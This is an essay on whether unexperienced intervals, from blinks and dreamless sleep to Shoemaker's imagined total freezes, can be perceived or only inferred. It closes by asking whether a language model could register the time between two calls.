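Later researchers have reproduced the basic illusion, but they do not all agree about its cause, and *The role of action intentionality and effector in the subjective expansion* describes several competing explanations. One, which *Saccade-induced temporal distortion* calls widely accepted, is that the stimulus seems to begin earlier than it does. Eye movements can also shorten apparent time. *Spatio temporal topography of saccadic overestimation of time* (2013) describes experiments in which, for about 300 milliseconds around a saccade, people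 underestimated the interval between two flashed bars and sometimes saw the bars in the wrong order. These results make it unlikely that the brain handles every interruption to sight by one simple rule.

In the stopped-clock illusion, the time of the eye movement counts towards how long the digit seems to last. In a sense, then, the person experiences a stretch of time in which she could not see properly, which may make the illusion look like better evidence for the critic than blinks are. But she does not perceive it *as* such a stretch. It seems to her, wrongly, that she was looking at a "1" the whole time. If waking worked like this, a sleeper would open her eyes and feel that she had been staring at the ceiling all night. Yarrow and colleagues add that the illusion occurs with every eye movement, but that people notice it only when they can compare it with something external, such as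 a ticking clock.

### From one sense to the whole mind

Blinks and eye movements are relevant to lapses short enough to fit within the specious present. If being short were enough to make a gap perceptible, blinks should be easy to notice. People usually miss them, even though they are awake and can compare what they saw just before with what they saw just after.

The critic can reply that blinks are a special case because the brain suppresses them, and nothing need suppress a faint. Without suppression, a lapse of the whole mind might be as obvious as a power cut. But a power cut is obvious because the eyes and brain keep working and register the dark. Suppression is needed only when a working system would otherwise register the loss. In a total lapse, the woman experiences nothing, not even darkness, so there is nothing to suppress.

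She also can't detect the gap by comparing her senses. When someone blinks while watching a light and listening to a tone of equal length, the light may seem slightly shorter than the tone. If she knew that they had started and ended together, she could work out that her sight had missed something, because she kept hearing the tone while she blinked. If all experience stops at once, no sense continues through the missing time for her to compare with the others.

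None of these experiments tested a total lapse, however. The participants were conscious throughout, with only one sense briefly interrupted, and their brains kept working. In the stopped-clock experiment, the time people added to the digit matched the extra length of the longer eye movement to within two milliseconds, so their brains must have registered how long the eyes took to move without their being aware of it. A person's brain also keeps working while she is in a faint or under an anaesthetic, so it might keep some count of the time and give her the impression, when she comes round, that she has been away for a while, even though she experienced nothing in between. But that impression would depend on what her brain had done in the meantime, and a system that had done nothing at all would have no count to draw on.

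## After sleep, is elapsed time remembered, felt or inferred?

A woman who wakes in the dark may think, before looking at a clock, that she has slept about five hours. If she is roughly right and her sleep was dreamless, she seems to know the length of an interval she never experienced. She may remember the interval, in which case she was aware of something while she slept. She may infer its length from how she feels now. Or she may somehow perceive it on waking, in which case the argument that unexperienced intervals cannot be perceived is wrong.

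### "I slept well and knew nothing"

Indian philosophers argued for centuries about a similar question. People who wake from deep sleep often say that they slept well and knew nothing, and the dispute was over how they know this. In the philosopher Evan Thompson's reconstruction, *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015), the Advaita Vedānta school held that they remember it, and the Nyāya school held that they infer it.

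The earliest version of the memory argument that Thompson knows of is in Vyāsa's commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras*, from the third or fourth century CE. Śaṅkara, an Advaita philosopher who lived around 800, gives the argument's premise, that we wake "with the remembrance that we slept happily and knew nothing" (quoted by the blogger ombhurbhuva, 2015, in *Evan Thompson on the 'memory'*).

1. On waking, a person knows that she slept peacefully and knew nothing.
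2. She knows this from memory, without reasoning.
3. People remember only what they have experienced.
4. So while she slept she experienced peace, and her own not-knowing.

The third premise also appears in the case against perceiving unexperienced intervals, where it shows that someone who had no experience has nothing to remember. Advaita philosophers instead use it to infer the experience from the memory.

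In this tradition, dreamless sleep is awareness without an object, in which a person sees, imagines and thinks nothing and has no sense of being the one who knows. Vyāsa believed that people can still recall whether their sleep was peaceful, disturbed or heavy.

Nyāya philosophers rejected the second premise. On their view, the woman finds that she remembers nothing and infers that she knew nothing. Advaita philosophers objected that forgetting does not prove unawareness, an objection Watts later made to Locke. Thompson supports this objection by citing patients under light general anaesthesia, some of whom hold a conversation by hand signals and afterwards deny having been awake.

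The Nyāya reply starts the inference from a different point. Nyāya philosophers set out inferences in five steps, and their stock example is a fire on a hill. There is fire on the hill, because there is smoke. Wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen. So there is fire on the hill. In Thompson's reconstruction, the sleeper's inference has the same form. She knew nothing, because her senses and mind were shut down. Whenever they are shut down, a person knows nothing, as after a blow to the head. So she knew nothing. Nobody recites this on waking, but Nyāya philosophers claim that the reasoning is implicit and proves sound when spelled out.

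Advaita philosophers then asked how the sleeper knows that her senses were shut down. If her reason is that she knew nothing, she is arguing in a circle. If her reason is that her senses feel refreshed, she must first have learned that refreshed senses were previously inactive, but she has never observed her own senses being inactive. She would have to infer that too, which would require another reason, and so on without end. Windt agrees with Thompson that this defeats the Nyāya inference.

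But the objection doesn't account for what she can learn from other people. She has seen her brother sleep through a thunderstorm without answering to his name, and get up rested. An Advaita philosopher may ask how the brother knows that he was unaware, but the brother's failure to answer is evidence that doesn't depend on his report. If she wakes rested one morning to find the floor wet under an open window, and has no memory of rain, she can infer from his case that she was unaware of it too. Her inference isn't circular, though its conclusion could be false, since she may have heard the rain and forgotten it.

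The point about forgetting also doesn't establish the Advaita view that awareness continues in dreamless sleep. If people can be aware and forget it, we can't infer from a blank memory whether they were aware. A positive impression doesn't prove much either. Thompson grants that people seem to remember childhood events they know only from family photographs, and that a sleeping brain might collect information unconsciously and leave the sleeper with the impression that something had been going on. He answers that the argument requires only that genuine memories of dreamless sleep are possible. That is a good reason not to define dreamless sleep as unconscious, but it isn't evidence that the woman who woke at four had been aware of anything.

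Each school's theory of the self made it hard to concede. In Advaita, the self *is* consciousness, so the self could not survive a night in which consciousness stopped. In Nyāya, the self is a substance that is conscious only some of the time, and only ever of an object, so a state with no object cannot be conscious.

If Advaita is right about the memory, the sleeper's night was not an unexperienced interval, and her knowledge of it is no counterexample. She could still have to infer how long she slept, because what she remembers has no particular length. "I slept peacefully and knew nothing" is as true after one hour as after eight. An awareness in which nothing changes is much like the state of Locke's imaginary man with a single idea, who loses track of time although he is awake.

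Thompson takes the feeling of a gap after sleep as a sign that some awareness lasted through at least part of the sleep. So when he writes that we are aware of the gap in our consciousness "from within our consciousness", he is not claiming that we perceive an unexperienced interval. He explains the feeling with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea of retention, the way a listener still holds on to a note that has just ended as part of hearing the next one. Someone waking up might similarly hold on to the sleep she is just leaving. But retention concerns only what has just happened, so she would retain the end of the night at most. Thompson accepts that there may have been earlier periods of complete unconsciousness, with the conscious parts merging in her memory.

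### What people report from dreamless sleep

To remember how long she slept, a sleeper would need to have had some experience of time during her sleep. Windt proposes that dreamless sleepers may experience the present moment and duration, with no other content. But on her account, this present is a single, slightly stretched *now* that is no longer part of a larger series, so the sleeper doesn't experience one thing following another. It is hard to see how this could give the sleeper a sense of having slept five hours rather than two.

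In *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016), Windt, Nielsen and Thompson argue that "dreamless" is a poor guide to whether a sleeper is experiencing anything. They define a dream as a hallucinated world in which the sleeper seems to be present. By this definition, isolated images, stray thoughts and bodily sensations are experiences but not dreams. They also allow for states with no content at all. They think experiments are still needed to determine whether sleep includes stretches without any experience.

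Researchers now study this by waking people up to 12 times a night and asking what they were experiencing. In non-REM stages 2 and 3 (stage 3 is deep sleep), roughly equal numbers of awakenings lead to reports of a dream, no dream, and a "white dream", in which the person feels they were dreaming but can't recall anything about it. Forgetting is the obvious explanation for white dreams, but Windt and colleagues conjecture that some are accurate reports of an experience that had almost no content to recall.

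It is hard to see how researchers could decide between these explanations from a report alone. Thompson thinks laboratories may have been asking the wrong question. Asking "What was going through your mind?" prompts people to search for thoughts and images, so he would also ask what they were *feeling* just before they woke. Windt objects that researchers would still need a way to tell accurate answers from mistaken ones, and would need to know whether people can reliably report that they experienced nothing.

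Some experienced meditators say they "witness" their dreamless sleep as a clear, peaceful state without thoughts. Thompson cites a 2013 study in which long-term Buddhist meditators had more fast gamma activity towards the back of the head during non-REM sleep than non-meditators did, and those with the longest training had the most. Gamma activity often accompanies conscious thought, so the finding is suggestive, but it cannot show that the meditators were aware at the time, let alone aware of time passing.

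When people recall a dream from stages 2 and 3, it is often static and seems to have lasted between 30 and 60 seconds. Someone who wakes from such a dream after five hours of sleep can remember, at best, a minute of her night, so she must estimate the rest from something other than her memory of the dream.

People with subjective insomnia overestimate how long they took to fall asleep and underestimate how long they slept. If researchers rouse them during REM sleep or stage 2, they claim more often than good sleepers do that they had already been awake. Windt and colleagues suggest some of them have experiences during sleep and mistake these for lying awake. If so, part of the night seems long to them because they experienced it.

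After a microsleep, many people also insist that they were awake throughout. Microsleeps are episodes of sleep, some shorter than a second, in which a person stops responding and her brain activity shifts. Such a lapse is short enough to fit within the specious present, and people miss it even though it affects more of the mind than a blink does. Microsleeps are an imperfect example of unexperienced intervals, because falling asleep often brings images and sensations, and Windt and colleagues think that in some cases there may be no fact about whether the person was asleep.

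### How a sleeping body keeps time

The evidence that the body keeps track of time during sleep is better than the evidence that sleepers experience that time. In 1999 Jan Born and colleagues at the University of Lübeck published an experiment in *Nature* on people who expected to wake at a certain hour. According to BBC News' *The body's alarm clock* (1999), 15 healthy volunteers, aged 25 on average, slept under observation for three nights. On two nights the researchers told the volunteers they could sleep until nine, but on one of these they woke them at six. On the other night they told them in advance that they would wake them at six.

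The researchers measured adrenocorticotropin (ACTH), a hormone that helps the body deal with stress, throughout the night. When the volunteers expected to get up at six, their ACTH rose substantially during the hour before. When they were woken at six unexpectedly, it did not rise in the same way. The Independent's *Hormonal 'alarm clock' is the key to waking on time* reports that in volunteers who expected to wake at nine, levels rose from eight.

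An ordinary daily rhythm can't explain this, because it would have produced the same rise at five o'clock on both nights. The volunteers had learned the hour only from the researchers, and their bodies responded as it approached while they slept. Maugh reported in *Stress Hormone Buildup Found in People Who Wake Up at Pre-Desired Time* that Born's team did not know what triggered the rise. The rise also doesn't imply that anyone was aware of the time at five in the morning. O'Shaughnessy's sleeper, who expects a phone call at 6.05, cannot single out that minute as *now*, even though his hormones might rise on schedule.

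Later work on cortisol, a related hormone, gives partial support. *Sleep, Cognition and Cortisol in Addison's Disease* describes the usual view that waking in the morning sets off a rapid increase of 50 to 60 per cent. *Awakening not associated with an increased rate of cortisol secretion* reports measurements from healthy volunteers both before and after waking, whereas saliva samples taken only after waking cannot show what happened earlier. The volunteers' cortisol was already rising before they woke, and the researchers found no evidence that waking changed the rate. This is consistent with the body preparing in advance, although the volunteers differed widely and the analysis did not test the effect of expectation.

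Waking at a chosen time would show more directly that people can track time while asleep. *Increased cerebral blood flow in the right frontal lobe area during sleep* describes 15 men who tried to wake at a set time one night; on another night, researchers woke them at 3 a.m. without warning. Seven of the 15 woke within half an hour of the set time. About 30 minutes before they woke, oxygenated blood increased in the right prefrontal cortex and the slow brain waves of deep sleep weakened. Neither change occurred in the eight who failed, or in anyone on the surprise night.

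With so few people, this is only a hint. The changes might also happen before any spontaneous awakening, whether or not the sleeper has been keeping time. The surprise night can't rule this out, because the researchers woke the sleepers. The ability to wake at a chosen time is also probably rarer than people think. In *Sleeping with time in mind?*, 98 per cent of questionnaire respondents said they had at some time woken when they wanted to without an alarm, but only 9 of 153 met the proposed criteria for a possible "self-awakener". When asked about these awakenings, 42 per cent said they woke more than once in the night. Someone who wakes several times and best remembers the time that happened to be right could easily overrate their skill.

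A sleeper doesn't need a special alarm to have some idea of the hour, however. Her body keeps working all night and is in a different state by the end of it. One of the things that changes is sleep pressure, the need for sleep that builds up while we are awake and falls while we sleep. It falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose, to use round numbers, that it halves every three hours. If it starts at P(0), then after *t* hours of sleep it is

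P(*t*) = P(0) × (1/2)^(*t*/3).

A woman who goes to bed with a sleep pressure of 100 is at 50 after three hours, 25 after six and 12.5 after nine. If her brain registers both her present level and her level at bedtime, it could in principle work out how much time has passed. A level of 25 alone is ambiguous, because it could follow six hours of sleep after a tiring day or three hours after an easy one, when she went to bed at 50. Sleep pressure also becomes a less useful guide to elapsed time as the night goes on, because it drops by about 21 points in the first hour and only 3 in the ninth.

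Her circadian phase, the point her body has reached in its daily cycle of temperature and hormones, is a different kind of trace because it depends on the time of day rather than on how long she slept. If she remembers going to bed at eleven, she can use it to work out the length of her sleep, give or take whole days. The sun has the same limitation in Locke's story of Adam and Eve. She could tell from her hunger and full bladder if she had slept through an extra day.

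Estimates based on such traces should go wrong when the traces mislead or the sleeper relies on a false assumption, and there is some evidence that they do. Moiseeva (1975) cites a finding by Lewis that people who wake from deep sleep underestimate how long they have slept. *Living Without Temporal Cues* describes a man who lived in a bunker in constant dim light and always thought it was earlier than it was. He had slept from about 23:30 to 06:00 before the experiment, and slept later in the bunker. The researchers think his error probably came from misjudging when he slept and woke. If he assumed he was keeping his old hours, he was relying on a regularity that no longer held, which is the kind of mistake Locke's account would lead us to expect. His estimates also varied with his circadian rhythm, so his body seems to have influenced them too.

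### The feeling that hours have passed

The hard case is someone who wakes with an immediate impression that hours have passed and can't say where it came from. The experiments on hormones and blood flow measured the body during sleep, not how much time seems to have passed on waking. The evidence for such impressions is therefore mostly everyday testimony, but there is no reason to doubt that people have them.

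On one view, a person who wakes from sleep perceives the interval that has passed. Her brain has registered how long it lasted, much as her eyes register light, and she is aware of the result. On the other view, her brain automatically infers the interval from her present bodily state and what she has learned about nights, and she notices only the conclusion.

The absence of conscious reasoning doesn't show whether elapsed time is remembered, felt or inferred, because Nyāya philosophers were right that a quick inference can feel like direct knowledge. Thompson quotes an illustration from Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. The narrator says that a waking man instinctively consults the order of the hours and reads off in a second how much time has passed. If he has nodded off in an armchair after dinner, he may believe he went to bed months ago in another country. Proust was writing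 fiction, but the impression he describes is immediate and also depends on the sleeper's unusual posture.

The sleeper's impression of how long she slept depends on her present bodily state, but that doesn't show that she fails to perceive the interval, since seeing a shooting star also depends on the present state of the eye.

We can tell some perceptions from judgements because they persist even when we know they are wrong. Two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. So we might ask whether a sleeper's impression of elapsed time persists when a clock contradicts it. *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* comes close to testing this. Sixteen people had the chance to sleep for eight hours on one night and five on the next, and woke to a clock that was accurate, fast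 or slow. After five hours, they reacted faster when they thought they had had eight than when they knew the truth, and after eight hours, they reacted more slowly when they thought they had had five.

The volunteers evidently accepted a clock that was three hours wrong, so any sense they had of the night's length was weak or easy to overrule. This is slight evidence against the view that they perceived the elapsed time. But the experiment was small and exploratory, and a person might believe the clock while the night still felt longer or shorter than it showed. Nor is an impression's persistence against contrary belief a reliable test of perception. Someone on a glass floor may know that it is safe and still keep thinking that she is about to fall, but nobody would say that she perceives a fall.

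It is more useful to ask what someone perceives when they wake with an impression of how long they slept. Suppose a man opens the door and his visitor sees at once that he is about seventy. She doesn't reason from his wrinkles and may be unable to say what gave his age away. We can grant that she sees that he is old, but she perceives only how he looks now, not the seventy years that made him look that way.

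The waking woman is in the same position. She may feel directly that it is late or that she has had plenty of sleep, but these are facts about her present condition. She doesn't experience the hours that produced it, just as the old man's visitor doesn't experience his childhood. This argument doesn't assume that everything based on a trace is inferred. The stargazer relies on a trace too, but she sees the shooting star first in one place and then in another. Someone listening to a ten-second pause in a concert can notice a cough near the beginning and a creaking seat near the end. The sleeper's impression has no such order. To know when the middle of the night was, she has to halve the total time she slept.

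A defender of perception could reply that this sets the standard too high, since we seem to perceive that a flash was brief without noticing an order within it. Perhaps the body clock and falling sleep pressure together make up a sense of elapsed time that tells us how long an interval was without revealing its parts. But the flash begins and ends within a single specious present, so the whole of it can be in the person's experience at once, while five hours of sleep cannot.

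If "perceive" means only that a dependable process registers the interval and produces a correct belief without reasoning, then some sleepers may well perceive how long they slept. In this sense the visitor also perceives the old man's seventy years. But the claim about unexperienced intervals uses "perceive" in a sense that requires awareness of the interval itself, so the sleeper is better described as automatically inferring how long she slept. Her estimate is more than a guess, and it can be good because her brain and body were active during the hours she missed.

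## If everything stopped for a year, could anyone find out?

A sleeper can work out how long she slept because other things kept going. She grew hungry, her need for sleep fell and the candle burned down. If everything else had stopped when she fell asleep and started again when she woke, she would have no such changes to go by, and neither would anyone else. In *Time Without Change* (1969), the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argues that people could still have good reason to believe that such a stop had happened, and could even say how long it lasted.

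Shoemaker is concerned with ordinary changes in things, such as changes of colour, size or position. Something always changes in the sense that Queen Anne's death recedes further into the past each day, but he doesn't count this as genuine change. He also accepts that, according to physics, our universe never stops changing. He is asking whether a changeless interval is conceivable, so he invents a world with different laws.

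### A world that stops in parts

All the matter in this world lies in three regions, A, B and C. People in one region can usually see into the others and travel between them. From time to time a region freezes. Nothing in it moves, grows or decays, and nobody can enter until it thaws. Visitors who enter right afterwards find year-old eggs still fresh and a year-old glass of beer with its head of foam. Even their best instruments detect no ageing.

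People inside a freeze don't notice it. A man who stops halfway through a sentence finishes it a year later, and neither he nor his listeners are aware of any interruption. But to anyone who was looking into another region when the freeze began, people there seem to vanish or appear suddenly, and saplings seem to turn into trees in an instant. These witnesses might at first refuse to believe that they had lost a year. Shoemaker thinks they would come to believe it after hearing from people in the other regions and, more importantly, after watching another region freeze.

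So far, the people in the frozen region are like Locke's sleeper. The year left no traces in their region but plenty outside it, and they can use those traces to infer that the year passed.

### The sixtieth year

The inhabitants use clocks in the regions that are still running to time each freeze, and find that it always lasts exactly one year. Region A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. So A and B should freeze together every twelfth year, A and C every fifteenth, B and C every twentieth, and all three every sixtieth.

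Over sixty years, this pattern produces 47 local freezes, with 20 in A, 15 in B and 12 in C. Exactly one region is frozen in 26 of those years, two regions in nine, and all three only in the sixtieth. The inhabitants can therefore observe 44 of the 47 freezes from outside. The other three happen together, so no region is left to observe from. Shoemaker supposes that the two-region freezes arrive on schedule, that nobody sees a freeze begin when all three are due, and that later freezes fit the original pattern.

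The pattern also fixes what the inhabitants' records will show around that year.

| Region | Last freeze before year 60 | Next freeze after year 60 | Usual number of years between freezes | Years between freezes on this occasion, by the inhabitants' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 63 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 56 | 64 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 4 | 8 |

If life had gone on as normal in the sixtieth year, they would have counted five, seven and nine years instead. So their records rule out an ordinary sixtieth year. Either everything stopped for a year, or there was no such year.

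Nobody perceives a frozen year while it lasts. Shoemaker argues that being aware of time passing involves at least a change in what one knows. Someone staring at an unchanging object may know that she has watched it for two minutes, and a minute later she knows that she has watched it for three. In a total freeze her knowledge can't change, because nothing can. Nobody perceives the year afterwards either, because every brain, clock and sapling is just as it would have been if the year had not occurred.

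But Shoemaker points out that people can later know about a state of the world that nobody could have known about at the time. For example, we have good reason to believe that the universe was once unable to support life. The inhabitants have reason to believe that everything stopped in the sixtieth year because this follows from a law that the 44 freezes they observed support.

The fourth step of the argument against perceiving unexperienced intervals was that anything available to a subject that bears on such an interval is a trace of it. This case shows that the step is too strong. The sixtieth year leaves no trace, since the world afterwards is the same as if it had never happened, yet the inhabitants infer it from traces of other freezes together with a regularity. The argument's conclusion still holds, because they infer the year and do not perceive it.

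### A law without the sixtieth year

The same records also fit a law under which total freezes never happen. Under this law, A has nineteen freezes, one every third year, and then goes four years without one before the pattern repeats. B has fourteen freezes and then a six-year break, and C has eleven and then an eight-year break. Each cycle lasts 59 years, and the next begins immediately.

Shoemaker prefers the original law because it is simpler. If that law is even possible, the inhabitants can verify total freezes the way people verify most generalisations, by extending a pattern they have observed. Anyone who prefers the 59-year law because nobody could ever verify a changeless interval is therefore assuming what they need to prove. Nobody ever observes a time when everyone is asleep, either, and Kierland, in *Time may pass even in a universe that doesn't change*, asks whether that alone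 should lead us to conclude that somebody is always awake.

This is a fair reply, but the 59-year law is fairly simple and describes exactly what the inhabitants would see. Shoemaker realises some readers will remain unconvinced, so he changes the example. The freezes now vary in length but always last more than six months, and they can partly overlap. Before each one, people in the region feel sluggish and find it harder to move their limbs. The longer the sluggishness lasts, the longer the freeze that follows.

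Suppose that, in the sixtieth year, people outside A see it frozen for only four months, although the sluggishness beforehand lasted as long as it normally does before a seven-month freeze. B and C could have been frozen too during the missing three months.

Shoemaker doesn't mention it, but the inhabitants could check this, because a total freeze would leave the same amount of time out of every region's record. Suppose sluggishness in B predicted a freeze of eight months and people observed five, while in C it predicted nine and they observed six. All three freezes are then three months short. Anyone who denies the total freeze has to say that three freezes broke the six-month rule, that each fell short of the length its sluggishness predicted by the same amount, and that this happens only when a total freeze is due. Shoemaker compares such moves to protecting the theory that objects disappear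 when nobody is looking at them.

In this version, the inhabitants can even tell how long the total freeze lasted. They infer its three-month length from the sluggishness before it and the lengths they observed, not from anything that happened during it.

### What would start the world again?

If nothing changes during a total freeze, it is hard to see what could end it. An event in B might thaw A, but when all three regions are frozen, no events occur anywhere.

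The difficulty is that we naturally assume any stretch of time just before an event, however short, contains enough to cause it. The first and last seconds of the frozen year are exactly alike, because nothing changed in between. If the last second was enough to restart the world, the first would have been enough too, and the freeze would have ended after one second. The same reasoning works for any shorter interval, so there could be no freeze at all.

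Saying that the thaw has no cause doesn't help, because it would then be a coincidence that every observed freeze had lasted a year, and the inhabitants would have no grounds to assume that the freeze in the sixtieth year would last a year too. They also can't say that events in neighboring regions end the local freezes, because they would then have no reason to expect a total freeze to end on time.

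Shoemaker gives up the assumption. In his world, a whole year frozen causes the thaw, and no shorter part of the year is enough. He compares this to an object that explodes after being red for an hour. In our world we would refuse to believe that the hour of redness was the cause and would look for a burning fuse. But he sees no contradiction in a world with no fuse to find, and he suggests that its inhabitants might need causes of this kind to explain even the local freezes.

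This is a high price. Shoemaker also reports an objection from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who doubted that the passing of time could be dismissed as no real change if time alone can cause things. A world that has been frozen for six months will thaw in another six, while one that has been frozen for eleven will thaw in one. We normally count a difference in what a thing is going to cause as a real difference in the thing. Perhaps, then, something does change during the frozen year, and Shoemaker admits that he cannot settle the matter. But such a change would not help anyone to perceive the year, since it makes no difference to any brain or clock until the thaw. (A paused computation raises no such puzzle, because something outside it can restart it.)

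### Leibniz on measuring empty time

In *New Essays*, Leibniz calls time and space "only kinds of order". An empty place in either, if there were one, would show only that something could have been there. On this view, saying that the frozen interval lasted a year can only mean that a year's worth of events could have happened in it.

Later in the same book, Leibniz says no one could establish how long such an interval was. Geometry gives the distance between a sphere's opposite poles even if the sphere is empty inside, so we can refute someone who claims that the poles touch. But a time without change gives us nothing to measure, so Leibniz says we could not refute someone who claimed that one world began as soon as another ended.

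The comparison works because space has more than one dimension, so a surveyor can measure a hole by going round it. Nobody can go round an empty part of time, which has only one dimension. Leibniz adds that if space were only a line and bodies could not move, the length of a gap in it would be just as impossible to establish.

But the inhabitants of the three regions have timed 44 freezes from outside, and they use the result to infer the length of three that they could not time, much as Locke's sleeper allows for the night from what he knows of other nights. Leibniz's two worlds have no such pattern. His claim therefore holds for a single empty interval with no precedent, which could have lasted an hour or a million years, but if Shoemaker's reasoning is sound, it does not hold for every empty interval. In *Time, change and time without change*, Warmbrod argues that this reasoning is not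 sound as it stands, given a plausible account of how people measure time, but that the same account supports a revised version, which still shows that time can pass without change.

### Kant on proving it

Immanuel Kant goes further than Leibniz in *Critique of Pure Reason* (A172/B214). He denies that experience could ever prove that a time was empty, whether by perception or by any chain of reasoning. He says that everything real we perceive has some degree of intensity, and that there are always smaller degrees between it and zero, so what looks like nothing may be something very faint.

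Kant's example is about space. Scientists of his day noticed that bodies of equal size differ in weight, and concluded that the lighter ones must contain more empty space. Kant replies that different kinds of matter could fill equal spaces completely but to different degrees, as heat can weaken throughout a room without leaving any part of it.

Kant uses "empty time" to mean time with nothing real in it, so a year in which eggs and beer existed but didn't change would not qualify. But his argument can be adapted to change. A region that seems frozen may only be changing extremely slowly. If everything in it ran at a billionth of its normal speed, a clock would advance by about three hundredths of a second in a year, and the beer would not taste flat to a visitor.

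Shoemaker replies that the inhabitants' science might support a theory on which change happens in minimum steps, all large enough for their instruments to detect. Another objection is that watching a frozen region requires light to leave it, which is itself a change. He answers that we could imagine an opaque curtain around the region, and the evidence would be that everything looks the same when the curtain lifts.

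The slow-change theory solves the restart problem, an advantage neither philosopher mentions. A very slow process could run throughout the year and then set the world going again. The inhabitants might reasonably prefer this to the idea that time itself causes the thaw. They have strong grounds for believing that a year passed with no change they could detect, but weaker grounds for believing that nothing changed at all. The first belief is enough to distinguish inferring a year from perceiving it, since three hundredths of a second of life, slowed to fill the year, would not seem like a year to anyone.

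### Berkeley and the year that never was

George Berkeley would have said there was no frozen year to discover. In section 98 of *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he reports that whenever he tries to think of time apart from the succession of ideas in his mind, he is "lost and embrangled" in difficulties. He concludes that time is nothing apart from that succession, and that we must estimate a mind's duration by the number of ideas or actions that follow one another in it. On this view, the soul always thinks, because there is no time in which it does not. Locke, by contrast, held that duration continues whether or not anyone has ideas.

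Berkeley knew that this had strange consequences. In a 1730 letter to the American philosopher Samuel Johnson, quoted in Grzeliński's Polish article on his philosophy of time, *Zagadnienie czasu w filozofii George'a Berkeleya*, he wrote that the resurrection comes the moment after death. He added that we confuse ourselves when we measure the time of one mind by the succession of ideas in another. By this reasoning, the eight hours a woman spends in dreamless sleep are part of the time of people who stayed awake but not of her own, so there is no unexperienced interval for her to perceive.

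Local freezes make this hard to accept. If a man in A stops mid-sentence and a woman in B waits a year to hear the end, Berkeley can say that the year occurred in her time and not in his. But when the man looks across at B, he finds her a year older and the saplings grown, and he can explain this only by relating his ideas to what happened in her year. Berkeley remarks in the section before that a servant easily understands an order to meet his master at a certain time. If the servant falls asleep on the way, the master waits for an hour that, on Berkeley's account, the servant never had, and they need a common time to make sense of the missed appointment.

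The total freeze is easier for Berkeley to explain because nobody is left waiting through it. He could adopt the 59-year law and say that one year followed directly after another. The inhabitants can only reply that the frozen year makes sense of their other observations, especially the three freezes that were equally short.

Berkeley's view makes the existence of an interval depend on someone having ideas during it. The freezes give us reason to treat existence, perception and inference as separate questions. When region A freezes alone, its people cannot perceive the year, but the year exists and they can infer it. When all three regions freeze, nobody can perceive the year, but people may still have good reason to infer it. If everything stopped only once, without warning or precedent, nobody could perceive or infer the interval, but that would not mean it hadn't happened.

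That possibility seems to threaten all our measurements of time. For all anyone can tell, the world may have stopped for billions of years since lunch, although the hour hand has gone round only once. Shoemaker replies that such stops wouldn't make any of our observations easier to explain, so the simplest theory that fits our experience leaves them out. He concludes that "it could never be sensible to believe" that undetectable stops occur, though he doesn't call them meaningless or contradictory. A woman who checks her watch after lunch can therefore trust it, but her belief that nothing stopped is also an inference, not a perception.

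## Could a language model register the time between two calls except by inference?

Shoemaker imagined a world that stops and starts again, and language models routinely stop and start in a similar way. Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question, reads the answer and returns an hour later with another question. During that hour, the model does no work on the conversation. Nobody knows whether language models have experiences. If one does, and only while it is computing, then the hour is an unexperienced interval for it. The interval is also inactive, unlike a night's sleep, during which the brain keeps working.

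A language model can't use hunger to estimate how much time has passed, as a sleeper can on waking. It could register an hour between two calls only if something in its processing of the second call differed depending on whether an hour or a minute had passed.

### What happens between calls

A *call* is one request to a model, from the arrival of its input to the end of its output. The input, or *context*, is usually the whole conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. For each new token, it runs the context through its weights, a huge set of numbers that its developers fixed during training and that chatting with the model doesn't change.

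When the reply ends, the conversation remains as stored text. The server may also cache intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, so it doesn't have to compute them again. It can delete this cache at any time and rebuild it from the text.

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system built at Ant Group handles idle models. After a set time without requests, such as a minute, the system drops the model's cache and frees the graphics processors (GPUs) for another model, keeping a copy of the weights in the server's ordinary memory. When the next request arrives, the system removes the other model and loads the weights back onto the GPUs. Restoring GLM-5.2, a large model, this way takes about three to four seconds, while starting it from scratch takes more than four minutes.

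These interruptions were frequent when Shi and colleagues simulated the system using a week of real requests to services on 1,100 GPUs. With a one-minute threshold, returning requests woke each GPU about 99 times a day. Half the periods when a model was parked lasted about a minute or less, but periods of more than an hour made up most of the parked time.

While the user is at lunch, the GPUs that produced the last reply may be processing other people's requests, but nothing from that work enters the user's conversation. When the user returns, they may notice that the first reply is slow to appear, but the model can't, because the delay comes before its computation begins and adds nothing to the context.

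### A pause of any length

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a computer can suspend a reply after any token, for as long as its operators like, without affecting the rest of the reply. The same is true of a pause between two turns of a conversation and, in principle, of a pause partway through computing a single token. Brains are different, because if we could pause a cook's brain while she was boiling a pan, he says, the pan would boil over.

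His claim covers chat systems of the kind available in early 2024. He excludes systems that use tools, reason at length before they answer, or carry memories between conversations. Reasoning does not affect the argument, because it consists of more tokens, and a pause between two of those has no effect either. Tools and memory do matter, because they can add something to the next call that would not have been there after a shorter gap. A tool may be a clock, and a memory file may contain notes from a chat that the same user had in another window that afternoon. But the model receives this information as new input, and without it the pause would still have no effect.

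Shi and colleagues tested something close to Shanahan's claim. Their system can interrupt a low-priority reply, save the unfinished work, let other work use the GPUs and resume the reply later. If the wait exceeds fifteen minutes, it normally starts the reply over. When they made the software deterministic and had the model always choose the most probable next token, interrupted replies continued exactly as they would have without the pause, token for token. They confirmed this on a smaller model and, for single requests, on GLM-5.2. The model was in much the same position as the man in Shoemaker's story who stops halfway through a sentence and finishes it a year later.

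Under ordinary conditions the match is only approximate. The rounding of the arithmetic can depend on which other requests the GPUs are handling, and a tiny difference in rounding occasionally changes which token comes next. The length of a gap could therefore affect the reply even when the text is the same. For example, if a server deletes the cache after a long gap but not after a short one, it has to rebuild the cache, perhaps with slightly different rounding. But rounding also varies with traffic from other users, so even a model that could somehow detect these differences would learn very little from them about how much time had passed.

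The time between two calls leaves no gap in the model's context. If the last token of the model's reply is number 812, the user's next message starts at number 813, whether it comes five minutes or five days later.

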